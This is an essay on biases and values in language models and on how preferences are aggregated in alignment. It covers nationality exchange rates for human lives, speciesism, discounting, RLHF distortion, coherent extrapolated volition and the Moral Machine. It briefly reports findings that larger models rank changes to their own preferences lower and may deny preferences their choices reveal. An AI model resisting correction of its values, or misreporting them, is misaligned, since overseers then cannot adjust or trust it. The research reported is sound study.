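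The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. Their feelings right after reading a tweet may also have faded. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on hostility between parties. Both audits are more than three years old, and companies can change their rankings at any time, so the figures describe these feeds as they were then.

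### "We are" and "they are"

Language models can pick up in-group favouritism from human writing before anyone rates their answers. In *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases*, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested 56 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, by generating 2,000 sentences from each that began with "We are" or "They are". They counted a model as showing in-group solidarity if its "We are" sentences were more likely than its "They are" sentences to be positive, and out-group hostility if its "They are" sentences were more likely to be negative.

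Of the 56 models, 52 showed solidarity and 50 showed hostility. The prompts named no group, so the test resembles Tajfel's minimal group experiments, in which people favoured members of their own group based only on a label. The simplest explanation is that models reflect a pattern in the text they were trained on. But the number of biased models doesn't show whether they exaggerate that pattern, since a model could favour "we" more or less than human writers do. The models are also from an earlier generation, and people seldom ask current chatbots to complete a sentence from its first two words.

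### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to compare human lives directly. They used forced choice, in which a model sees two outcomes, must say which it prefers, and may answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would appear to have no preference. They then gave each outcome an average score μ (mu) and a spread σ (sigma), choosing the values that best fitted the answers to this formula:

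chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ is the function that converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers varied the number of people saved and fitted a curve for each country:

value of saving N people = a × ln(N) + b

On this curve, each tenfold increase in the number saved adds the same amount of value. Two groups of people are equally valuable to the model when their curves reach the same height, and the ratio of their sizes at that height is the exchange rate.

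OpenAI's GPT-4o made choices that valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American lives. Its choices also valued American lives well below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. When asked directly, the model may deny having any such preference. Ordinary American favouritism would put Americans first, so for an American user this ranking reverses the usual bias without correcting it. An impartial model would value all these lives equally. GPT-4o's choices also put the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans.

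Newer models still produce consistent rankings of this kind. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) applied the same method to seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus. Scores fitted to some of each model's choices predicted the rest correctly 93 per cent of the time for lives from different countries, 94 per cent for animals of different species and 99 per cent for people of different religions. *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) also reports clear differences in which people, companies and countries AI systems favour.

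### What a forced choice can hide

A model that values two lives equally still has to pick one when the only answers are "A" and "B". *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan et al., 2025) therefore repeated the comparison of lives with two rating scales. One had four points and no middle, so the model had to favour one country. The other had a neutral fifth point for valuing the lives equally. The paper found that adding this option could produce very different results.

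*Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models in a similar way, though it did not specifically compare lives by nationality. The models could answer that they preferred both options equally or that their preference depended on circumstances. When asked to state their preferences, they gave these neutral answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A ranking built only from forced choices would have hidden these answers.

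The formula for exchange rates creates another difficulty. If the two countries' curves have the same slope a, then:

exchange rate = exp(gap in b ÷ a)

Suppose a model's gap in b between Japan and the United States is 0.23, with every σ equal to 1. When the numbers saved are equal, the model chooses the Japanese only 56 per cent of the time. If a is 1, the exchange rate is about 1.3 American lives for each Japanese life. If a is 0.1, the rate is about 10, because the model barely distinguishes between saving one person and saving ten. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a slight preference for one nationality combined with low sensitivity to the number saved. That low sensitivity would also be a fault, but a different one from valuing an American life at a tenth of a Japanese life.

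Defenders of forced choice can point out that the preferences aren't random. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models had circular preferences, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, less than 1 per cent of the time. Some real decisions also don't allow a neutral answer. If a hospital has one bed left, software that ranks patients has to put someone first, and a slight bias could decide every close case in favour of the same group. Forced choice is a poor measure of how much more a model values one group, but it can help designers predict what a system will do when it has to break a tie.

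### Does the ranking affect what a model does?

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether their models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. The models wrote essays, grant summaries and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. One version might promise to save the lives of 1,000 people from a country the model had ranked high, and the other the lives of 1,000 people from a country it had ranked low. A panel of other language models compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcomes.

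The table shows how often the panel preferred the first version in each comparison, leaving out ties. The brackets contain 95 per cent intervals.

| First version compared with second | Wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51.2% (48.7 to 53.6) |
| Plea for strong effort, ordinary prompt | 76.8% (71.8 to 81.8) |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1 to 65.7) |
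| Harmful cause, no cause | 40.5% (35.7 to 45.3) |

The models' rankings had no detectable effect on the quality of their work, even across 8,400 pairs. The other rows show that the models could do better or worse work, and that the judges could tell the difference. The models wrote worse when success would have funded something harmful, so they didn't ignore consequences altogether. The rankings alone are therefore weak evidence that models pursue the interests of favoured nationalities.

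Most people who worry about favouritism probably care more about who receives help than about essay quality. Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences carried over into their advice on donations but had mixed or no effects on task performance. So a model could translate equally well for everyone and still steer a donor towards one country. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models because of the cost.

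### Whose values do the models express?

In 2026, The Economist asked 25 leading models the questions in the World Values Survey and compared their answers with those of human populations, according to an extract in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026). The survey has mapped moral beliefs across about 100 countries since 1981. In the resulting chart, as the investor Tunguz describes it, one axis runs from traditional, religious values to secular ones, and the other from a focus on survival and basic collective needs to individualism and self-expression. The models cluster in the secular, self-expressive corner, far from most countries' populations.

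These models don't reflect humanity's average values. They may reflect those of a narrower group, and Tunguz attributes their position to the training data. Their makers' nationality doesn't seem to determine where they fall, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash are close together at the self-expressive extreme. The chart doesn't measure in-group favouritism, since a secular individualist can be as partial to her own group as anyone else. It is still relevant because a model that reflects the values of one part of the world may favour that part without expressing hostility to the rest.

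A model's exact position on such a map may depend on the survey's format. Khan and colleagues tested earlier models with survey questions in which they reordered the answer options or asked for a number instead of the full text of an answer. These trivial changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The newer models may be steadier, but a researcher would have to repeat the survey in several formats to find out.

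Telling a model to answer like people from a particular country may not solve the problem. Khan and colleagues tried this with 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. After the researchers used software to improve the prompts, the ratio was still 1.9, so people from another country were, on average, a better guide to a country's answers than a model told to imitate it.

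### Pigs, dogs and fish

Early research on speciesism in AI focused on language. *Speciesist bias in AI* (Hagendorff and colleagues, 2022) examined which words appear together in the text used to train language models and found patterns that deny animals mental capacities. The researchers expected the models to reproduce these patterns because they learn by predicting words from context. They also noted that developers were working to reduce sexism and racism in their models but made no similar effort for animals.

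Later tests of models' answers had mixed results. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė and colleagues (2025) gave language models the Speciesism Scale, a questionnaire designed for people, and most scored as slightly less speciesist than the average human participant. But on SpeciesismBench, a new test, most models did not judge speciesist statements to be morally wrong and often treated them as acceptable.

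When the researchers gave the models statements to continue, the models also often elaborated on those about pigs, cows and chickens or accepted them neutrally, but almost always refused to continue those about cats, dogs or dolphins. This reflects the line that many people draw between animals they eat and animals they keep or admire. A model can therefore express less speciesism than people on a questionnaire and still apply people's distinctions when it writes. Jotautaitė and colleagues see this as weak evidence against the hope that aligning AI with human interests will automatically align it with animals' interests.

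In *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals*, a Nautilus article, Singer and Tse (2025) compare older and newer chatbots. In October 2023 they asked models to analyse the ethics of a farmer who poisons the animals on his neighbour's farm, and they varied the species. For chickens, pigs, cows, horses, fish and shrimp, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually ignored the animals' welfare and discussed the harm to the neighbour instead. Anthropic's Claude 2 did only slightly better. In November 2025, ChatGPT listed the suffering and death of the fish among the ethical issues.

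Singer and Tse also repeatedly asked for the world's ten most pressing ethical issues. GPT-5.1 included animal welfare or cruelty in six of ten runs, but never in the top three. The models' responses to requests for meat recipes had changed little since 2023, and they still gave recipes for any animal except cats and dogs.

This is encouraging but limited evidence that newer models reflect speciesism less when they discuss ethics. Six runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. The fish question had also changed slightly, from a "fish meat farmer" to a "fish farmer". Singer and Tse tested only ChatGPT and Claude, and OpenAI has released newer models since. The recipe test is closer to everyday use, and there the models still distinguished between dogs and chickens. They may give chickens less weight than dogs, or their developers may have blocked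 recipes that would upset customers, in which case the models would be reflecting the customers' speciesism.

### Money now or later

Mazeika and colleagues also tested models' patience. They offered each model a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the amount the model treated as equal to $1,000 now. If that amount was $2,000 after a year, for example, money a year away was worth half as much as money now.

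GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve:

weight after n months = 1 ÷ (1 + k × n)

A larger k means more impatience. With a k of 0.1, chosen here for illustration, money keeps 45 per cent of its value after a year and 14 per cent after five years. A constant discount rate that also left 45 per cent after one year would leave only 2 per cent after five. Mazeika and colleagues therefore take the result as a sign that large models give considerable weight to the future. The hyperbolic curve also fitted better as models became larger, although the researchers left out models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve.

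But someone who discounts this way can abandon a plan to wait. At a k of 0.1, $1,200 in three months is worth $923 today, so the model would take $1,000 now. If both payments were a year further away, the $1,000 would be worth $455 and the $1,200 would be worth $480, so it would choose the $1,200. GPT-4o's pattern therefore resembles human present bias, but every question included an immediate payment, so the researchers didn't directly observe the model reversing a choice.

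In more recent tests, GPT-5.2 and Gemini leaned towards patience, but the small model Qwen3-4B could be extremely impatient. Designers therefore can't assume that a model has either copied or corrected people's impatience.

A model's apparent patience may also depend partly on whether researchers ask it to explain its reasoning. Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values. In some trials, the models had to explain their reasoning before giving a rating. Of the six values tested, this requirement changed the ratings most for long-term versus short-term orientation.

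### Future people, named victims and the status quo

None of these tests shows how a model weighs future generations. The money questions concern one recipient, so they can't show how a model would treat a stranger born in 2150. Zhou and Ackerman's comparisons cover religions, animals, countries and policies, but not dates of birth. The AI Values Dashboard has categories for countries, companies, sports and Pokémon, but none for future generations.

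Researchers could adapt the existing methods fairly easily by asking a model to choose between saving 100 people today and saving various numbers of people a century from now, with "equal" and "it depends" among the possible answers. They would need to tell the model that both rescues were certain to work. They could then ask people the same questions to find out whether the model reflected, amplified or reversed human neglect of the future.

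There is also little evidence on status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are. In the closest study, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rank possible changes to their own preferences. Larger models tended more strongly to rank a change lower if it would reverse a strong preference. But a model that resists changes to its own preferences might still readily advise a user to change jobs or a government to change its pension system.

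To test for visibility bias, researchers could repeat the identifiable victim experiments with a model and compare the donations it recommends for identified and statistical victims. The choice of human benchmark would matter, because a model trained on many descriptions of the classic experiment might show the textbook effect and so amplify a bias that people have only weakly.

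## Who is counted when preferences are added up?

Animals and people who aren't yet born can't rate an AI system's outputs, so a system trained on human ratings gives their interests weight only to the extent that its raters care about them. Designers can include them by assigning weights to their interests, appointing representatives for them, or estimating what they would want. But each method depends on choices about who matters and how much, which rating data can't settle.

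### Three choices before anyone votes

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum argues that designers who want a system to follow society's values must first decide whose views or interests count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them into one ranking or decision (aggregation).

Baum's main example is a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to travel. The passengers gain by arriving sooner, but other people also bear the harm from the extra energy use and pollution. Only the passengers have standing, meaning that only their preferences are counted. The designers may not have meant to exclude anyone, but they did so by choosing whose behaviour the car would learn from.

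How preferences are measured can matter as much as whose preferences are counted. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. Data from her driving would indicate that she wants speed, while her answers to a questionnaire would indicate that she wants to save energy. Either could be her true view, so the car's designers have to choose between her revealed and stated preferences.

The method of adding up preferences matters too. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever wrote to it on Twitter, and a small group who wrote constantly taught it to post obscenities. Baum suggests that giving each person an equal say might have produced better results.

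Designers can't avoid these choices by asking the system to work out who should have a say, because the system would first need to know whom to consult. Baum compares this to voting on who gets to vote. Women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

### Why animals and future people can't be raters

A cow can't read two answers and mark the better one. Researchers can watch what cows choose or scan their brains, but Baum points out that they would have to make sweeping assumptions to infer a cow's opinion from the results. They can't observe or scan people who will be born in 2150.

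Children are an intermediate case. About a quarter of the world's population was under 15 when Baum wrote, and they cannot vote. He thinks the harm from excluding them may be limited as long as their parents have a say, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. Future generations have weaker protection, since people tend to care less about them.

### How training hides disagreement

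Even people who can rate answers may have little influence if they disagree with the majority. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually fit one score to each answer and treat conflicting ratings as noise around a shared opinion. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, these scores rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

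*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, red second and green third. The other two rank red first, green second and blue third. If each person compares every pair, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. A model trained on these comparisons would favour red, although most of the group prefer blue to anything else. If green were not an option, blue would beat red by three votes to two.

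This isn't necessarily a fault, because Red is a compromise that nobody ranks last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, though critics reply that it also favours bland ones. More troublingly, the winner can depend on which alternatives are compared. Chatbots produce many near-identical answers, and these duplicates can change the scores of the others.

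Comparisons also don't measure how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information annoys 80 per cent of users, a loss of 1 unit each, and benefits the other 20 per cent by 10 units each. The average user gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but four in five raters mark the information down, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The ratings would be the same if each poorer student gained 1,000 units.

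An even split among raters can mean that half love one answer and half love the other, or that nobody cares. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, but two can under fairly mild conditions. Many developers discard even more information by keeping only the majority's verdict on each pair of answers, which makes a 51–49 split look unanimous.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much wellbeing this can cost. They describe standard RLHF as building a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everybody's ratings, then serving that user. They compare the best average benefit a model could achieve with the average it actually achieves. In the worst case, with one comparison per person, the ratio for any method is at least:

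(s ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−s) ÷ (1 − e^−s)

Here s measures how closely choices follow values, on a scale where the best possible answer is worth 1 and the worst 0. At an s of 5, a person choosing between those two answers would pick the better one more than 99 per cent of the time. Even then, the ratio is about 2.5, so in the worst case the model delivers only about 40 per cent of the achievable benefit. When s is high, standard RLHF can do at least twice as badly. Nash learning from human feedback, which selects the mix of answers that does best against its strongest rival in head-to-head comparisons, comes close to the minimum loss.

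Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a different remedy. They estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of one, so designers can take a wide range as a sign that people may disagree about the answer. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard scoring model gave the harmful answer the higher score for 25 per cent of these prompts. One version of the new method, which scored each answer near the bottom of its range, did so for 13 per cent, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only two percentage points lower than the standard model's.

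These methods can give a minority of raters more protection. They can't recover the interests of anyone who supplied no ratings at all.

### A dam that the living would approve

Suppose a town of 100 people is deciding whether to build a dam. The dam would give each of them 1 unit of wellbeing now, but it would slowly destroy a fishery, and 300 people who will live there in 50 years would each lose 0.5 units. If only the living count, the dam adds 100 units and the town should build it. If everyone counts equally, the future loss is 300 × 0.5 = 150 units, so the dam does more harm than good.

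A weight for future people and a discount factor can be added to the calculation:

value of the dam = 100 − 150 × w × δ^50

With no discounting (δ = 1), the town should leave the river alone if w is above 2/3 and build the dam if w is below it. If future people have full moral weight (w = 1), the decision flips when δ^50 is 2/3, which makes δ about 0.992. Discounting the future by just about 0.8 per cent a year is therefore enough to justify the dam.

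If the town used people's own discount rates to avoid an argument about δ, the choice of study could decide whether it builds the dam. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which those rates ranged from −6 per cent a year to infinity, partly because researchers measured them in different ways. At the lowest rate, the loss to future people would count as about 3,300 units, and at an infinite rate it would count as nothing.

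### Counting the same harm twice

The 100 residents may already care about their descendants. Suppose the town asks how much the dam is worth to them, and each subtracts 0.4 units out of concern for later generations. Their answers add up to 60 units instead of 100. If the town then includes the future people with a w of 0.5, their loss counts as 75 units and the dam fails by 15. If the residents had reported only their own gains, the dam would have passed by 25. Because the town has counted part of the harm twice, it rejects the dam once w exceeds 0.4 rather than 2/3.

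The same mistake can happen even if the town never counts future people directly. Suppose 98 residents each report only their own gain of 1 unit, while two impartial residents each report the dam's value to everyone, which is −50. The total is −2, so the two impartial residents outweigh the other 98. The town has counted the future harm once for each resident who took it into account.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that discussions of aggregation often confuse different kinds of preference. A person's all-things-considered preferences include her moral and social concerns, so they can't be added up as if they described only her own wellbeing. Double counting arises, for example, when a town votes on a dam and then treats the votes as measures of personal gain. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik draw a related distinction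 between moral aggregation, which combines values, and social aggregation, which combines different people's views.

The town can largely avoid the problem by asking residents only about their own gains and losses, then adding those of future people separately, but some cases remain difficult. If a grandmother lies awake worrying about the fishery, her distress is a loss of her own and belongs in the total, but her judgement that the dam is wrong does not. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer could express either a personal loss or a moral judgement.

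### Time × Scope

A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has proposed setting the weights openly. Beyond Singularity (2025), in *Beyond Short-Termism*, calls the proposal "Time × Scope" and argues that people's bias towards the present and towards their own group creates a lasting gap between their ethics and their behaviour. An AI system would choose the action with the highest value of:

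U = Σ δ^t × w_i × v_i(t), summed over every year t and every group i

Here v_i(t) is how well group i fares in year t on measures such as suffering or freedom. Beyond Singularity also uses a dam as an example but doesn't quantify its benefits and harms. The table applies the two suggested settings to the town's dam, with equal weighting for comparison.

| Setting | δ | w for future people | Future harm counts as | Decision |
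|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term and narrow | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.15 units | Build |
| Equal weight | 1 | 1 | 150 units | Don't build |
| Long-term and broad | 1.02 | 1.4 | 565 units | Don't build |

The long-term setting goes well beyond treating present and future harms equally. At a δ of 1.02, a harm in 100 years counts about seven times as much as the same harm today, and a harm in 500 years counts about 20,000 times as much. If the town had a stock of medicine that never spoiled, following the formula would mean saving it for the next year, every year, so nobody would ever receive any.

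Beyond Singularity presents a δ above 1 as deliberate compensation for present bias. But its formula applies δ to the effects themselves, which nobody has marked down, so it replaces a bias towards the present with a bias towards the future. A δ above 1 could make sense if the figures were already biased. For example, if raters had marked down future benefits by 2 per cent a year, multiplying by 1.02 for each year would almost restore the original values. The usual correction for present bias sets β to 1 and leaves δ unchanged.

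Effects that never end cause another problem. If the dam cost 1 unit a year for ever, the total cost would be 50 units at a δ of 0.98, but infinite at a δ of 1 or more. The total for a dam that cost 2 units a year would then also be infinite, so the formula couldn't show which dam was worse.

In reply to a reader's comment, Beyond Singularity suggested multiplying each effect by a confidence term that shrinks as forecasts become less certain. The system would also ignore anything more than 250 years away unless confidence was above 0.15. A time limit makes the totals finite, but it can also make the weight given to a harm drop abruptly. If confidence fell by 1 per cent a year, a harm in year 250 would count more than 11 times as much as a harm today, and one in year 251 would not count at all.

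The proposal is stronger on openness. An assembly of experts would set permitted ranges for δ and w once or twice a year, public feedback would adjust the values within those ranges, and a constitution would fix the outer limits. Residents who object to a w of 0.2 for future people could see the number and argue about it, which they can't do when the same weight is implicit in a model trained on millions of ratings. But public feedback would come only from people alive at the time, so it could pull the values back towards the bias they were meant to correct. Beyond Singularity acknowledges that interest groups could capture the process, and leaves open how animals would be represented.

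The town can be this open without using a δ of 1.02. It could publish the threshold of two-thirds and ask residents whether a person living in 50 years should count for more or less than that. Residents may agree about the dam even if they disagree about the exact weight.

### Speaking for those who are absent

The town could appoint proxies instead of choosing a weight directly. A proxy tries to describe what an absent person or animal would say. People who miss a meeting already let trusted friends vote for them, and Baum cites proposals to give future generations representatives in today's democracies.

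Proxies don't remove the need for a weight, because the town must decide how many votes they get. If one proxy represents all 300 future people, the dam passes by 100 votes to one when the proxy has a single vote, but fails by 300 to 100 when the proxy has a vote for each of them. Votes also don't reflect how much each person stands to gain or lose. The proxy could stop the dam with just over 100 votes, equivalent to a w of just over 1/3, even though each future person would lose only half as much as each resident would gain. The original calculation required a w of more than 2/3.

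The town also has to choose the proxies, who will be living people with interests of their own. A proxy who already dislikes dams may sincerely believe that future people will dislike them too. But unlike a fixed number, proxies can ask questions and raise harms the town had overlooked. This helps most when nobody is sure what the absent people would want.

### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want if people were wiser. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky calls the wish for box B part of Fred's volition, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

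The proposal extends this from boxes to moral questions. Yudkowsky describes coherent extrapolated volition as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we would like to be. The system would build models of people's minds, estimate how their wishes would develop, and act where those wishes agreed. A strong and settled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent. The system would also need more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent one.

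This is an ambitious form of reflective preference, and it would probably weaken present bias. But the calculation includes only humans' wishes, so animals would count only as much as people would care about them after reflection. The same is true of the 300 future people if the calculation covers only humans who are already alive, as is usually proposed. Their loss would be enough to stop the dam if the residents, on reflection, gave each of them more than two-thirds of a resident's weight.

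Nobody can build such a system today. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal: it is difficult to implement, and people's values might not converge. It also reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. Baum adds that reflection doesn't always improve people's values. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Reflecting in groups could cause other problems, including in-group favouritism.

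### Moret's version for all sentient beings

Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes extrapolating the wishes of every sentient being, including animals and possible digital minds (software that can feel). Anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient would be counted.

Moret imagines that the company that built the system extrapolated only its chief executive's wishes, or only those of men. After enough reflection, men might want to treat women's interests as equal to their own, but few people would accept the plan on that basis, because women would be harmed if men did not. Moret thinks leaving out animals carries the same kind of risk, and that factory farming is a reason to expect humans to neglect them. The stakes could also be larger, because software is easy to copy and a system that ignored digital minds might allow suffering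 on an enormous scale.

According to Moret, the computer scientist Stuart Russell objects that human preferences already include concern for animals, so a system that also counted animals directly would care about them more than people do. The objection is partly about double counting, which designers could reduce by leaving out people's concern for animals when they add up human preferences. It also assumes that people's level of concern for animals is the right one, and Moret answers this well with an analogy. A system that counted women directly might care about them more than men do, but that is no reason to leave women out.

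Another objection is that nobody knows what a squirrel would want if it could think for longer. Moret accepts this, but points out that people can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either. The problem is much worse for a squirrel, though, because a squirrel capable of moral reasoning might have little in common with the original, while a person who knew more and thought faster could still recognise many of her old concerns. The squirrel's present interest in avoiding pain seems a safer guide than its extrapolated wishes.

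Under Moret's proposal, the system would count only those who exist at each moment, adding others as they came into existence. Moret has a good reason for this rule, since a system that counted everyone who would exist after its decision could meet its goal by creating vast numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes and then satisfying them. But the rule is awkward in the case of the dam, because the fish would count immediately while the 300 future people would have no standing until after the fishery was gone.

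The rule works better for harms the system can stop once the victims exist, such as continuing cruelty to digital minds. For irreversible harms, future people would still depend on people alive now caring about them. The town could address this by also counting people who will probably be born whatever it decides, which would remove the incentive to create easily satisfied minds. But it would have to forecast who those people are, and large decisions can change who is born.

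### Someone still has to choose

All these proposals depend on somebody's judgement. An assembly has to set w, a town has to pick proxies, and designers have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate and what counts as better thinking. Baum concludes that designers can't avoid ethical decisions by promising to follow society's values. If they want to include future generations, they must say so at the start and justify it with a reason other than society's instructions.

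The usual reply is that leaving out animals and future people is also a choice. It sets w, the weight on their interests, to zero, so they count only as far as the raters happen to care about them, and zero needs as much justification as any other number. This answers the claim that using ratings alone is neutral, but it doesn't show that designers would choose a better number. An arbitrary w of 1.4 could do more damage than admitting that the right value is unknown.

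Uncertainty about w matters less when every plausible value leads to the same decision. If reasonable people put the weight of a future person anywhere between 0.8 and 1, they can reject the dam without agreeing on a figure. If their estimates run from 0.3 to 1, the calculation can't settle the question, and the town should probably look for a smaller dam or a way to protect the fishery.

Whoever controls whose preferences count also has a reason to manipulate that choice. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of a later paper by Seth Baum, warns that people could try to change who makes up society, through fertility policy or genocide. Digital minds would make this easier, because someone could win a vote by making a million copies of one that shares their views. Refusing to count the copies would prevent this, but might wrong them if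 they were sentient. The summary recommends using ethics to judge which attempts at influence are acceptable and governance to restrain the rest.

### The Moral Machine and Germany's rules for self-driving cars

In one real case, officials writing rules for self-driving cars declined to follow a widespread preference. In the Moral Machine, an online survey, people decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it couldn't avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reported on almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest overall preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

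In 2017, before the survey's results came out, a German government ethics commission published rules for automated driving. When an accident is unavoidable, the rules prohibit cars from distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age or sex. They allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries, and they put human life ahead of animals and property. The commission broadly shared the public's preference for saving humans and limiting casualties, but rejected the public's preference for saving the young.

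Baum's three choices help explain why the survey couldn't have settled the matter. The survey gave standing to whoever found the website and chose to take part, so the results don't represent the world's population. It measured their preferences by making them choose between two outcomes, so anyone who wanted the car to ignore age had no way to say so. Adding up the answers turned a tendency to favour the young into a possible rule for cars, which many respondents might have rejected if they had considered it as a rule.

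The case doesn't show that the commission corrected a bias. Some people would spare a child over a pensioner because the child has more years to lose, which is a reason, not just a prejudice. The commission put equal treatment first. Whether officials or companies may overrule a majority this way is a separate question from whether they choose well. The disagreement didn't benefit animals, because the commission and most of the survey's respondents both ranked them below humans.

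## Should an AI system depart from the values of the people it serves?

People in the Moral Machine survey strongly preferred saving the young, but Germany's rules for self-driving cars depart from that preference. Advocates of such departures disagree about how far to go. Some want AI systems to depart only from people's behaviour, and to hold people to values they already profess. Others would also override values that people sincerely hold, such as the view that a hen's suffering doesn't matter. Opponents worry that either policy would give a few designers power over everyone else's morals.

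### Saying one thing and buying another

The mildest case for departing from people's values starts from the gap between what they call right and what they do. *How the Human Psychological "Program" Undermines AI Alignment* (Beyond Singularity, 2025) contrasts systems that imitate people's behaviour with systems that aim at their declared ideals. According to the post, 90 per cent of people oppose factory farming, but 99 per cent of the meat sold in the United States comes from industrial farms. Between 60 and 70 per cent say they usually prefer eco-friendly brands, but only about 25 per cent buy them when they cost at least 10 per cent more.

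*Beyond Singularity* attributes part of this gap to present bias and to habits such as moral licensing, in which people use a good deed to excuse a later lapse. A system that learned from people's purchases would learn these lapses too. If it learned from their ideals instead, it would hold them to a standard they had set themselves, so they would have little reason to accuse it of imposing someone else's.

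The post gives no sources for its figures, and its farming example compares a share of people with a share of meat. A deeper objection is that people can profess a value without giving anything up. A shopper who says she prefers green brands but won't pay 10 per cent more may be weak-willed, or may just have given the answer that sounded better.

Defenders can reply that people are better at stating principles than at following them. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) make this claim in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* and recommend that developers write down rules for a system before training it, instead of inferring its goals from observed behaviour. Their main argument is statistical: a developer who learns only from human behaviour has assumed that humans are the whole relevant population, and collecting more human ratings won't test that assumption.

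Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) had already proposed, in *Why we need biased AI*, that developers deliberately choose a system's values by selecting training examples that show ethically desirable traits. They thought neutral data was a myth. Both proposals make a system's values easier to see and criticise, but they leave developers to decide which rules or traits are right.

### A floor beneath local values

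Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, would override some values that people both hold and act on. They want every AI system to meet a minimum standard, whatever its users prefer. The system should aim for competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. For example, it could write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial, even if that would increase sales. If it can't answer within all these limits, it should refuse.

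Developers would check each part of the floor against something other than approval. They would use forecasting scores for accuracy, real-world results for competence, and the model's own internal probabilities for honesty. Lawfulness means respecting rules that apply predictably to everyone. Above the floor, the system would adapt to local customs and to genuine disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. It would leave a value to local preference if no external benchmark shows that one side is right and acting on either view would meet the floor.

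Kazeev and Phan argue that widely held preferences can keep whole societies in trouble. In the World Values Survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe is never justifiable. In an EU survey, 68 per cent of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Where officials hire their relatives, a job-seeker has good reason to look for a relative in the ministry. An assistant that reflected local practice would help her write to that relative, and would do the same for many other applicants. In-group favouritism would then become harder to escape, because each person has a reason to favour insiders while everyone else does. An assistant that met the floor would decline to help applicants get around the hiring rules.

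The competence requirement also counteracts some present bias, because developers would judge advice by its results rather than by how much the user liked it. But Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine which results count. The woman with the $2,000 windfall wants to save when she plans ahead and wants to travel on the day, so somebody still has to choose between those goals.

Critics can object that publicly negotiated norms have a legitimacy that researchers' principles lack. Kazeev and Phan answer that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that a fair procedure doesn't guarantee a good result. They add that training on ratings isn't democratic anyway, since it reflects whichever raters the developer paid. This is a good reply to defenders of current training methods, but a much weaker one to a proposal to let citizens vote on the rules.

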